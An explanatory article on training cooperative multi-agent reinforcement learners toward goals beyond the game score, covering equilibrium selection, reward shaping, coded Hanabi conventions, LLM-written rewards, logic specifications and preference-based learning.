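# Training cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learners toward outcomes people want beyond the game score

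## Cooperative learning agents and what the game score leaves out

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, its environment returns a number called the reward, and over many repetitions the program shifts towards actions that earned more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, or MARL, puts several such programs into one environment, where the result of each program's action depends on what the others do. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reserves "cooperative" for programs that all share a single reward. For instance, a team of warehouse robots might receive one point for every shelf that reaches a workstation, no matter which robot carried it.

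Training a team on one shared score is simple to set up, but the score leaves out much of what people want from the team. For example, a score of one point per shelf doesn't specify which robot should take which aisle, or whether a human worker in the same aisle should be able to predict where the robots will turn. If people care about these things, someone has to add them to the training. Doing so may raise the original score, lower it or leave it unchanged, and it is often hard to know in advance which will happen.

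### The team-reward Markov game

An *agent* is one of the programs making decisions. Its *policy* is the rule that maps what it has observed to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. All the agents' policies together form the *joint policy*.

To write the training problem down, researchers often use a team-reward Markov game, a model of repeated joint decisions in which every agent receives the same reward. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by six ingredients:

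- a set of agents $\mathcal{I}$;
- a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, each a full description of the situation at one moment;
- a set of joint actions $\mathcal{A}$, where a joint action lists one action for every agent;
- a transition function $T$, which gives the next state for each state and joint action;
- a reward function $R$, which gives the team's reward for a joint action in a state;
- an episode length $L$, the number of time steps before the game ends.

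At step $t$ the game is in state $s_t$, the agents produce a joint action $a_t$, the team collects $R(s_t, a_t)$, and $T$ supplies the next state. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the *return*. Training looks for the joint policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,T}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{L} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over any randomness in the policies and the environment. Many papers also multiply later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1, so that early points count for more. The objective can reflect what people want only through $R$. Two joint policies with the same expected sum are therefore equally good under this objective, however different they look to someone watching.

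The definition lets every agent see the whole state, which many tasks do not allow. For those tasks, Amato uses a related model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which each agent chooses actions based on its own history of actions and observations. In the worst case, the computation needed to find the best joint policy in this model grows roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the problem, so practical methods find policies that work well, without proof that no better policy exists.

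### Learning alone and learning together

A very small game is enough to show the difficulties. Two robots stand between two landmarks, and each moves left or right once. The team scores 10 if the robots cover both landmarks and 0 if they end up at the same one.

| | Robot 2 goes left | Robot 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 goes left** | 0 | 10 |
| **Robot 1 goes right** | 10 | 0 |

The simplest way to train them is *independent learning*: each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats the other as part of the environment. In independent Q-learning (IQL), agent $i$ keeps an estimate $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ of the return it can expect if it takes action $a_i$ after history $h_i$. After every step it corrects the estimate:

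$$Q_i^{\text{new}}(h_i,a_i) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i^{\text{old}}(h_i,a_i) + \alpha\,y, \qquad \text{where } y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i^{\text{old}}(h_i', b)$$

Here $r$ is the shared reward, $h_i'$ is the agent's history after the step, $b$ ranges over the actions it could take next, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. The target $y$ is an estimate of the return, equal to the latest reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next step. The update moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to $y$. The formula does not include the other agent's action, although $r$ depends on it.

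Suppose that early in training, robot 1 happens to go right in 7 tries out of 10 and robot 2 in 8 out of 10. Robot 1 then earns an average of 8 by going left and 2 by going right, so it learns to go left. Robot 2 earns an average of 7 by going left and 3 by going right, so it learns to go left too. Now both go left and score nothing. Each robot's estimates were correct for its partner's earlier behavior, but that behavior has changed. Researchers call this problem *nonstationarity*. Because all the agents learn at once, each agent's environment keeps changing. IQL can still perform well, but Amato notes that nonstationarity may keep it from ever converging, and that nobody yet knows which assumptions would guarantee that it does.

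*Centralised training with decentralised execution* is the usual alternative. During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm uses all the agents' observations and actions, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own history. One family of these methods learns a value for the whole team and splits it into a part for each agent. Value decomposition networks (VDN) make the team value a plain sum of the parts, while QMIX allows any combination in which a rise in one agent's part never lowers the total. Another family keeps a separate policy for each agent and adds a central critic, a network that evaluates the joint situation during training and is not used afterwards. MAPPO is the common example, and IPPO is its counterpart without the central critic.

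More information in training does not always help. VDN cannot represent the table above, because it gives each robot one number per landmark, and no choice of numbers adds up to 10 in both mixed cells and 0 in both matching ones. If the training data cover the four cells equally, the best-fitting sum predicts 5 everywhere, so only an accidental imbalance in the data can make the team favour one pair of landmarks. Amato reports that central critics have no theoretical advantage over independent critics under mild assumptions (one being that all agents update at the same time on the same data), and that in experiments they often do about as well and sometimes worse.

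### Several equilibria, one score

If training does settle down, it may have settled at what game theory calls a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In the landmark game, it is an equilibrium for robot 1 to choose left and robot 2 to choose right, because the score falls from 10 to 0 if either robot switches alone. The reverse is also an equilibrium, with the same score. In a third, worse equilibrium, both robots flip a fair coin. The team then averages 5, and neither robot can improve on that alone, because left and right give the same average score when the other robot is flipping a coin.

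The problem of choosing one equilibrium from several is called *equilibrium selection*. The usual way to narrow the choice is to keep only the Pareto-optimal equilibria. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) defines a joint policy as Pareto optimal if no other joint policy would raise one agent's reward without lowering another's. This rules out the coin flip but doesn't separate the two solutions worth 10, and in a game with a shared reward, no criterion based only on that reward could separate them.

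A tie like this can cause practical problems even when nobody prefers one of the tied outcomes. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the problem precisely. When every agent sees the whole state, a single controller issuing joint actions can treat the team as one agent and reach the best value. But if the agents choose separately, each may pick its part of a different best joint action, and the resulting combination can be bad. Replacing the 0 in the table with a penalty for crashing can make that combination arbitrarily bad.

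Distributed Q-learning, one of the methods Amato describes, can get the agents to agree. Each agent keeps only its best results, on the optimistic assumption that a low score came from a partner's mistake. In the landmark game, both robots would then value left and right at 10 each and still have no way to choose. The method therefore also stores the action that raised the estimate, so that both robots keep their actions from the same successful attempt. This works in games without hidden information or randomness. Which attempt they keep depends on the order in which they tried actions during random exploration.

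More elaborate methods leave the same gap unless their designers fill it. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* that a common class of learning methods has been proven to converge once it gets near a stable equilibrium, but the proofs don't establish which equilibrium that will be. They add a correction for how one agent's learning affects its partners' learning. In small games such as the Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best if both go after the large prey, the correction made training end in the cooperative solution more often, but the researcher still has to supply the target.

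### Breaking a tie, helping the team learn, or costing points

An *additional desired outcome* is a result or pattern of behaviour that people want but the game score does not reward. How hard it is to achieve depends mostly on how it relates to the score.

What people want beyond the game score may only decide between outcomes that score equally well. Suppose robot 1 has a weak battery and the charger is next to the left landmark. The operator would like robot 1 to take the left landmark, and the team can do this without losing any points. Liu and colleagues assume this kind of case in their theory, where the equilibrium they prefer is one of several that all give the maximum task score.

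A desired outcome may instead help the team learn. The worked example is really of this kind. Two companies share a warehouse, and each either saves space or works for speed. If both save space they get 9 each, and if both work for speed they get 5 each. If they choose differently, the space-saver gets 3 and the other gets 6. (This is not strictly a team-reward game, because the companies' payoffs can differ.) Both matching choices are equilibria, but the scores already favour saving space. Two companies working for speed stay there, because the first to change drops from 5 to 3. Guidance that moves one company to saving space can get both to 9. An outcome of this kind is a training aid, and should be judged by whether the game score goes up.

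The hard case is an outcome that lowers the score. If the operator wants both robots at the same landmark, perhaps because there is only one camera, every joint action that satisfies the operator scores 0. Better training does not remove this conflict, so someone has to decide how many points the outcome is worth. Liu and colleagues assume that the additional outcome does not conflict with the task, so their results don't show how to handle this case. Their assumption is easy to check in a payoff table with four cells, but nobody has the full table for a large game.

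Whichever relation holds, the mechanics tend to be similar. The *extrinsic reward* is the reward the environment gives for the task, and its sum over an episode is the extrinsic return, or game score. An *intrinsic reward* is one that the designer adds, here usually to measure the desired outcome. For the robot with the weak battery, it could be minus the distance to the left landmark. The name is slightly misleading here because it comes from work on signals that an agent generates for itself, such as curiosity or novelty, whereas the designer specifies this one. Training maximises the extrinsic reward plus the intrinsic reward, with the latter generally multiplied by a weight that can change the game score a good deal.

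### The games

*Simple Spread* is a navigation task from the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, in which agents move as points on a flat surface. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a task in which N agents must cover N landmarks, with rewards for staying close to landmarks and penalties for collisions. It is the landmark game above with more room and more time.

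*Hanabi* is a card game in which two to five players see everyone's cards except their own. The team plays cards of five suits in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player uses one of a limited number of tokens to give a teammate a hint, discards a card to regain a token, or plays a card without seeing it. The score is the sum of the highest card reached in each suit, so a perfect score is 25. Strong teams rely on *conventions*, such as which card a player discards by default. Several conventions would work, but each is useful only if teammates share it.

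In *Overcooked*, agents share a small kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as they can. For each one, they put up to three ingredients in a pot and wait for the soup to cook. They have to divide the work as they go and keep out of each other's way. Researchers built the game to study how AI agents coordinate with people.

In the *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC), a team of learning agents fights battles from the strategy game StarCraft against a team of bots whose policies never change. The agents share the goal of winning, and they can achieve it without using the strategy the designers intended.

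Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced *Melting Pot*, a set of over 80 test scenarios, in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. Agents train in a "substrate" (the map and its physical rules) and are then tested in the same substrate alongside a background population of agents they have never met. Each player receives its own reward, and the games range from pure common interest to outright competition, so only some fit the team-reward model.

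### The order of the work

To add an outcome to any of these games, researchers first state it in a form that training can use, either as a written reward or through judgements collected from people. They then choose whether to guide the whole team or a single agent whose behaviour leads the others to follow. After training, they test the agents, preferably with partners or conditions that the agents did not meet in training. Finally, they compare the team's scores with those of a second team trained on the game score alone. They need both the extrinsic and intrinsic returns for each team, because the extrinsic return alone can't distinguish a team that achieved the outcome without losing any game score from a team that ignored it.

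## Writing the desired outcome as a reward

Suppose again that the operator wants robot 1 at the left landmark because its battery is weak. The training program needs a number after every step rather than a sentence, so someone has to find a quantity that the simulator can compute and that rises as the robot gets closer to doing what the operator wants.

In Simple Spread with three agents and three landmarks, Liu and colleagues gave one agent an intrinsic reward based on its distance to a target landmark. In one version, the target is always the same entry in the agent's list of landmarks. In the other, it is the landmark whose distance to the nearer of the agent's two teammates is largest, recalculated at every step. If the distance to the nearer teammate is 1 unit for landmark A, 2 for B and 3 for C, the target is C, and an agent 2 units from C receives −2.

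Even a goal as simple as "get close to the landmark" can be written as more than one reward. Liu and colleagues describe the fixed-landmark reward in one place as minus the distance and in another as inversely proportional to the distance. An agent that moves from 4 units away to 3 gains 1 under the first reward and about 0.08 under the second. Closer in, a move from 0.5 to 0.25 gains 0.25 under the first and 2 under the second. So minus the distance gives steady guidance from anywhere on the map, while the inverse gives almost none until the agent has nearly arrived. Neither reward depends on the battery, so if someone moves the charger, both still send the robot to the old place.

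### Two Hanabi conventions in code

Conventions are harder to write down than distances. Liu and colleagues coded two for two-player Hanabi. The first, "5 Save", protects the 5s. Each suit has only one 5, so a team that discards it can no longer complete that suit. The coded reward is:

$$r_{\text{5 Save}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if a teammate holds an unhinted 5 and the agent gives a hint} \\ & \text{that names neither rank 5 nor the colour of an unhinted 5} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

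If the teammate holds an unhinted red 5, the possible actions score as follows.

| Agent's action | Reward | Effect on the red 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hints "5" | 0 | The teammate knows it is a 5 |
| Hints "red" | 0 | The teammate knows its colour but not its rank |
| Gives a different hint | −1 | None |
| Discards a card | 0 | None |
| Plays a card | 0 | None |

The last two rows show the gap in this reward. An agent that never hints is never penalized, whatever happens to its teammate's 5s. The reward is 0 even when the agent has hint tokens available and discards instead. Limiting the penalty to hints does make sense when no tokens are left, because the agent cannot save anything then.

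The game score discourages agents from never hinting, because a team without hints has to play blind. Agents are more likely to withhold hints only in some situations. Suppose the most useful hint would point out a playable 1 while the teammate also holds an unhinted 5. The agent can avoid the penalty by discarding, which leaves both cards unhinted. Liu and colleagues treat a high intrinsic return as strong evidence that their agents adopted the convention. Their guided teams also did well on the game score, so they can't have given up hinting altogether. But an intrinsic return near 0 only shows that the agent rarely gave the wrong hint, so a count of the 5s it saved would be better evidence.

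Hanabi players also use the term "5-save" more narrowly than the coded rule does. MIT ESP's *X15728 Hanabi II Splash 2023* (2023), a class handout, defines it as hinting a 5 that is on the *chop*, the position of the card that a player discards by default. The coded rule covers a 5 anywhere in the hand. A teammate who has just drawn a 5 may be several discards away from losing it, and the hint token may have better uses in the meantime, but the code gives −1 for each of those uses.

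The second convention, "The Chop", is about which card to discard. An agent gets 0 for discarding its rightmost unhinted card, −2 for discarding a different card while it still has an unhinted one, and −1 for any discard when every card in its hand has a hint. Hinting and playing always give 0, so an agent can avoid these penalties too by never discarding.

The code may not pick the card that human players would, depending on how the software orders a hand. H-Group, whose published conventions are the source of many of these terms, defines the chop as "the oldest unclued card", where a clue is a hint. Liu and colleagues describe it in prose as the *newest* unhinted card, and in code as the *rightmost*. According to Board Game Arena's *Tips hanabi*, that site's interface adds new cards on the left, so the rightmost card is the oldest and the code matches the human convention. In a simulator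 that adds new cards on the right, the rightmost card is the newest and the code reverses the convention.

Either version makes discards predictable if the teammate knows which one is in use. But players have a reason to prefer the oldest card, because, as Board Game Arena explains, a card that has gone a long time without a hint is probably useless. If the chop is the newest card, every newly drawn card is the next to be discarded, and in a two-player game the teammate has one turn to save it.

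The rule also penalises some good discards. Suppose the team has already played the red 1, and a player holds a second red 1 with both its colour and rank hinted. Discarding this worthless card regains a token, but the code gives −2 if the player has any unhinted card. H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet* describes another case, the "chop move", in which a teammate signals that the card on the chop is important without hinting it directly. The player then treats the next unhinted card as the chop. An agent that correctly discarded that card would get −2, because the code works out the chop from hints alone.

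### Paying for the means

People want hints about 5s only because they expect them to lead to better games. Designers often reward a means like this because the real goal comes too late or too rarely for agents to learn from.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use a three-state example to show how badly this can go. An agent earns 0 in a waiting state, −1 in a middle state and a large reward $M$ in a goal state. Each attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. In the middle state the agent can stay or move to the goal state, and from there it returns to the waiting state.

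With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, an agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps per cycle waiting, one step in the middle state, and one at the goal. It earns 99 in 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. If the designer changes the reward in the middle state from −1 to 5 to encourage progress, the full cycle earns 105 in 102 steps, about 1.03 per step, but an agent that stops in the middle state earns 5 on every step. Training on the new reward therefore teaches the agent to stay there. Under the original reward, staying there earns −1 per step, the worst result any policy can get.

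In Overcooked, a designer might give an agent a point each time it picks up an onion. The agent could then collect points without cooking any soup by repeatedly putting the onion down and picking it up again.

### Potential-based shaping

One remedy is to take the point back when the agent puts the onion down. The designer gives every state $s$ a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number that expresses how promising the state is. The agent then receives the change in potential as it moves from state $s$ to state $s'$:

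$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the same discount factor that training applies to later rewards. Researchers call this *potential-based shaping*.

To see what it does to a whole episode, let the agent pass through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$ and add up the discounted bonuses:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

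Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the designer sets the potential of the final state to 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent's actions cannot change this term because it depends only on the starting state.

For example, let $\gamma = 1$ and let the potentials along an episode be 0, 2, 5 and finally 0. The bonuses are 2, 3 and −5, so the last one cancels the first two and the sum is 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bonuses are 1.8, 2.5 and −5, and their discounted sum is still $1.8 + 0.9 \times 2.5 + 0.81 \times (-5) = 0$.

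Setting the potential to zero at the end keeps the bonuses from favouring some endings over others. If the last state kept its potential of 5, the agent would finish 5 points up, but if the episode ended in a state with potential 2, it would finish only 2 points up.

Shaping is easy to confuse with the distance reward in Simple Spread. Suppose a robot starts 3 units from a landmark and the episode ends after three moves. Let $\gamma = 1$, and let the potential be minus the robot's distance to the landmark until the episode ends, when it becomes 0.

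| | Robot walks to the landmark | Robot stays where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the distance, after each move | −2, −1, 0: total −3 | −3, −3, −3: total −9 |
| Shaping bonus, after each move and at the close | 1, 1, 1, 0: total 3 | 0, 0, 0, 3: total 3 |

The plain distance reward gives walking 6 points more than standing still. Under shaping, the two episodes earn the same total, and only the timing of the rewards differs.

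### What shaping can and cannot change

For a single agent, shaping lowers the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$, so their ranking doesn't change and the best policy remains the best. Ma, Wang and colleagues credit this result to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

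The multi-agent version follows from the same sum. If all agents but one keep their policies fixed, shaping changes the remaining agent's return by the same constant whatever it does, so switching policies gains or loses exactly what it did before. An agent can therefore gain by switching alone with shaping only if it could without shaping, and vice versa, so the Nash equilibria are the same, including the bad ones. Ma and colleagues attribute a more general version, in which the potential can change over time, to Devlin and Kudenko (2012).

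But these results don't establish which equilibrium the agents will learn. In the example with two robots and two landmarks, shaping gives no guidance when each robot makes only one move, because every action gets the same bonus. Shaping can make a difference if the robots need several steps to reach the landmarks. Suppose the designer gives robot 1 a potential that rises as it approaches the left landmark. Robot 1 receives bonuses immediately as it moves left, while the matching deduction comes at the end of the episode and takes longer to affect its value estimates. Robot 1 is therefore likely to go left more often early in training, and robot 2 then learns to go right. Shaping makes this solution more likely than the opposite one, which is also worth 10, but can't guarantee it.

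Potential-based shaping cannot make a lower-scoring outcome optimal. The operator with one camera wants an outcome that scores 0 instead of 10. A starting potential of 4 changes these totals to −4 and 6, which still differ by 10. To make the camera outcome optimal, the designer needs a reward whose total differs between the two episodes by enough to make up for the lost points. This gives up the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same, so a mistake in the reward can change which policy is best.

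### Newer ways to write the signal

All the methods so far require a person to write the reward as a formula. Some outcomes are hard to express that way, such as players behaving like a real football team. Ma and colleagues trained all eleven players on one side in Google Research Football, a simulated match, and rewarded only goals. Teams trained with standard methods learned to win with odd tactics. In the hard version of the task, one player dribbled towards the goal while the others ran to the sideline or gathered in a corner.

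They used CLIP, a model that converts pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting description get similar lists. At each step the program draws the current state as an image and compares it with an instruction, such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics". The potential is the cosine similarity between the two lists:

$$\Phi(s \mid l) = \frac{\langle \tau_I(s),\, \tau_L(l)\rangle}{\lVert\tau_I(s)\rVert\,\lVert\tau_L(l)\rVert}$$

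Here $\tau_I$ and $\tau_L$ convert the image and the instruction $l$ into vectors, and the potential is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction. The program applies the shaping formula to this potential, with the final potential set to 0, and adds the resulting bonus, multiplied by a weight, to the goal reward. Training lasts 300 rounds. Every 50 rounds, a larger vision-language model receives a replay of the last episode and the record of the previous instruction, and picks the next instruction from a prepared list. In one run, the instructions were attack, defend, dribble, attack, formation and dribble, in that order.

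After about 28 million steps, the guided team had a higher win rate than all the comparison teams at both difficulty levels, although most of them learned faster at first on the easy level. One comparison team also used shaping, with a potential based on how threatening each position on the pitch was in data from the 2018 World Cup. The guided team also passed, shot and kept possession more than a team trained with the same learning method, MAPPO, but rewarded only for goals. When Ma and colleagues kept a single instruction throughout, the style of play followed it. The attacking instruction led to many shots, and the dribbling instruction led to many successful passes.

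Ma and colleagues aimed beyond the score, for play that people would recognise as sensible football. Their evidence of such play is thinner than their evidence on winning. The six measures of style were passes, pass success, shots, shot success, possession and goals. Several of these are close to the score itself, and none measures formation. They also walk through one good attack, but having people who know football rate many matches would be a better test. Because they use shaping, the instruction can't have made a sensible style optimal if it wasn't already. It must have worked by steering a limited amount of training towards a different solution. Shaping also limits the damage when CLIP misjudges a picture, because an agent can't collect the same bonus repeatedly by returning to a picture with a high similarity.

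Another way to avoid writing the formula by hand is to have a language model write it as a program. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, tried this in Overcooked, which gives 20 points for a delivered soup and nothing for the work leading up to it. The language model gets a description of the task and of the data available from the simulator. It writes four reward programs, each of which gives every agent its own bonus at every step. Automatic checks reject any program that has the wrong inputs or outputs, gives random results or fails when some data are missing, and they cap the size of the bonuses. Urgun and Gungor train a new team for 21 iterations with each program that passes. They rank the programs by the game score alone and send the results back to the language model, which writes four more.

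The model also receives diagnostics. One measures how unevenly a program spreads its bonuses between agents. If two agents collect bonuses of 30 and 10 in an episode, the imbalance is $|30-10|/(30+10) = 0.5$. The others measure whether the agents receive bonuses at the same time and how strongly one agent's actions depend on the other's.

The game scores rose in all four kitchens.

| Kitchen | Game reward only | Best program, round 1 | Best program, round 2 |
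|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

One of the baseline figures is wrong. In Coordination Ring, Urgun and Gungor report a score of 13 but only 0.15 deliveries, which at 20 points each would give 3. A figure of 0.65 deliveries would fit both the score and their statement that deliveries rose nearly twelvefold, and the improvement is large with either figure.

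The aim was only to learn the game faster. The comparison team had no bonuses, so the table doesn't show that the language model writes better rewards than a person would. Each program trained only one team, and the margins of error cover variation between test episodes, so it is also hard to say how much the scores would change in a second training run. Ranking programs by the game score protects against one that rewards picking up onions, because a team trained on it would deliver few soups and the program would rank low. But the ranking also makes the method unsuitable, as it stands, for an outcome that lowers the game score, because a program whose team achieved the outcome but delivered slightly fewer soups would lose to higher-scoring programs.

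Formal logic is a third option, and it requires the designer to specify exactly what must happen and when. *SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) uses strategy logic, a language for statements about which strategies exist for which agents. Its introductory example has a ship and a pirate on a small grid. One formula requires that for every pirate strategy, the ship has a strategy that always avoids the pirate and eventually reaches its destination. If the designer swaps the formula's first two parts, so that one ship strategy has to work against every pirate strategy, nothing can satisfy the formula, because the pirate can wait on the ship's route.

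A formula might require that the ship always stay more than 1 unit from the pirate and eventually come within 1 unit of a harbour. The formula is either true or false, so it is not much use as a reward on each step. The program therefore replaces each condition with a margin that is positive when the condition holds. For "always" it takes the smallest margin so far, for "eventually" the largest, and for "and" the smaller of the two parts' values.

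| Step | Distance to pirate | Distance to harbour | "Always" margin | "Eventually" margin | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the pirate later catches the ship, the "always" margin falls to −1 and can't recover, however long the ship then stays in the harbour. In an ordinary sum of rewards, enough points for the harbour could outweigh the capture.

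The agent still maximises the sum of these rewards over the episode, so it can earn a higher total by failing the formula than by satisfying it. A ship that collects −2, −2, −2 and 1 satisfies the formula with a total of −5, while a ship that collects −1 four times never satisfies it but totals −4. The second ship still scores higher under the discount factor of 0.99 that Rafieioskouei and colleagues use. Their proof that training maximises the chance of satisfying the formula assumes that such cases do not occur.

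They tested the method against opponents with varied strategies in a chase game, Google Research Football and a version of StarCraft. The most relevant comparison replaces only the formula, using an ordinary shaped reward instead. In a football exercise with two defenders, the version with the formula scored up to 15 more goals against familiar opponents and up to 20 more against new ones. In one StarCraft battle, the formula raised the win rate by up to 30 percentage points against familiar opponents and up to 35 against new ones, though both versions eventually won nearly every time against familiar opponents.

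These formulas mostly restate the task. The one for football lists ten checkpoints on the way to the goal, then a shot on target, then scoring, along with conditions such as keeping the ball from the defenders. The aim was therefore to help the agents learn the game itself. Logic could express a desired outcome beyond the score just as well, but these experiments don't test that.

Even a formal specification can have a loophole like the one in "5 Save". The football formula joins its checkpoints with an operator called "weak then", which is satisfied once its first part has happened. A player who reaches the first checkpoint and then keeps the ball until time runs out therefore satisfies the literal formula without shooting. Whether the numerical reward has the same loophole depends on the margins the designers assigned to each checkpoint. The experiments counted actual goals, so the results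 would have shown whether a team was exploiting the loophole.

### Checks before training

Most of the problems above can be found without any training. The easiest check is to write out a few short episodes by hand, some good and some bad, and compute the reward for each. For "5 Save", a good episode might be one where the teammate draws a 5, the agent gives two urgent hints about other cards, and the agent then hints the 5 just as that card reaches the chop. In a bad episode, the agent discards on every turn until the teammate discards the 5. The coded rule gives −2 to the good episode and 0 to the bad one.

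A repaired rule could give −1 whenever the teammate has an unhinted 5 on the chop, a token is available and the agent doesn't hint that card. The good episode now scores 0 and the bad one loses at least a point. But this creates another loophole, because the agent can't be penalized once it has used all the tokens. The designer has to score the episodes again after each change and add a new episode for each loophole.

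It also helps to look for ways an agent could earn the reward signal without producing the outcome. The designer can start by testing very simple policies, such as an agent that never hints, one that never discards, one that stands still and one that acts at random. If any of these scores close to the maximum, the signal needs more work. The designer can then look for loops, in which the agent returns to an earlier state with more reward than it had before. Marklund and colleagues give two further warning signs: a high-reward goal that the agent can't reach often, and a state that is useful on the way to the goal, has low true reward, and is easy to stay in or revisit. If an environment has both, even a small bonus for the intermediate state is risky.

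Another way to test a reward is to measure it on a team trained only on the game score. In Liu and colleagues' navigation task, unguided teams gradually scored better on the reward for approaching the landmark farthest from the teammates, but not on the reward for approaching a fixed landmark. The first reward partly overlaps with playing the game well, so a high score on it is weaker evidence that the guidance worked.

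Automatic checks like those of Urgun and Gungor catch programs that crash or return numbers of the wrong size, but the coded "5 Save" rule would pass them all. To catch its loophole, the designer should choose a separate measure of the outcome before training, such as the number of 5s the team discards, and keep it out of the reward.

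## Learning the desired outcome from human judgements

It is hard to write a formula for whether a worker can predict where the warehouse robots will turn, because that depends on the worker. But after watching recordings of two shifts, the worker can probably say in which one the robots were easier to predict. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* trains agents on comparisons like this.

The usual procedure has four steps:

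1. A team plays, and the program stores recordings of whole episodes or short segments.
2. A judge looks at two recordings at a time and picks the better one or declares a tie.
3. The program fits a *reward model*, a network that gives a number to every step, so that the steps of the preferred recordings add up to more.
4. An ordinary multi-agent algorithm trains the team on those numbers.

The *offline* version uses existing recordings, and the team never plays during training. In the *online* version, the program keeps sending the judge new recordings as the team improves.

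### From a comparison to a reward

Most of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the statistics of paired comparisons. Let $R(A)$ be the sum of the reward model's numbers over episode $A$. The model then gives the probability that the judge prefers $A$ to $B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives episode A a total of 3 and episode B a total of 2. The predicted probability that the worker picks A is $20.09 / (20.09 + 7.39) = 0.73$. The loss (minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the worker's answer) is 0.31 if the worker picks A and 1.31 if the worker picks B. If the worker picks B, training reduces the loss by raising B's total and lowering A's, each in proportion to the 0.73 probability the model gave to A. If training could adjust the totals directly, a step of size 0.5 would change them to 2.63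 for A and 2.37 for B, and the predicted probability of B would rise from 0.27 to 0.43.

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, so comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point. Adding the same constant to every episode's total is harmless. But a reward model that is 1 too high on every step fits comparisons between segments of equal length just as well as the correct model. If the length of a game can vary, a team trained on this model has an incentive to prolong it.

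The learned reward is also in different units from the game score. A difference of 1 between two episodes means that the judge would pick the better one 73% of the time, so a designer who adds the learned reward to the extrinsic reward still has to choose a weight. Alternatively, the designer can show the judge the game score as well, ask which episode is better overall, and replace the extrinsic reward with the learned one. The operator with only one camera could then say whether two robots at one landmark with no points is better than robots at two landmarks with 10 points.

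### One verdict for several agents

Suppose that three robots produced the two episodes above, and that their true contributions were as follows.

| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode A | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Episode B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The worker prefers A, although robot 3 blocked an aisle in A and behaved well in B. If the reward model is a sum of one term per robot, training on this preference raises all three terms for A by the same amount and lowers all three for B, which encourages robot 3 to block the aisle.

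More comparisons can correct the mistake if robot 3 also blocks aisles in rejected episodes. If robots 1 and 2 make up for it every time, the blocking always appears in the preferred episode and the model cannot learn which robot is at fault. So the recordings need to pair each agent's good and bad behaviour with varied behaviour from its teammates.

*Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical example of the problem, a dataset in which several people with different levels of skill each operated one robot. The paper also plots the output of a reward model designed for teams against the true reward in one StarCraft battle, and the model's output did not match the true reward.

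### Dividing the verdict through the value function

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, divide the verdict without asking the judge for anything more. Their offline method also skips the reward model, because a team trained on a faulty reward model inherits its errors. They use the fact that a value function already implies a reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q_{\text{tot}}(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_{\text{tot}}(s')\right]$$

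$Q_{\text{tot}}$ is the team's expected return after joint action $a$ in state $s$, and $V_{\text{tot}}$ is the value of the state that follows. If $Q_{\text{tot}}$ is 10, $V_{\text{tot}}$ is 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the implied reward for the action is 1. The program puts these implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts $Q_{\text{tot}}$ until the totals fit the judge's answers. A penalty keeps the rewards from growing without limit, as they otherwise tend to when the judge always gives the same answer.

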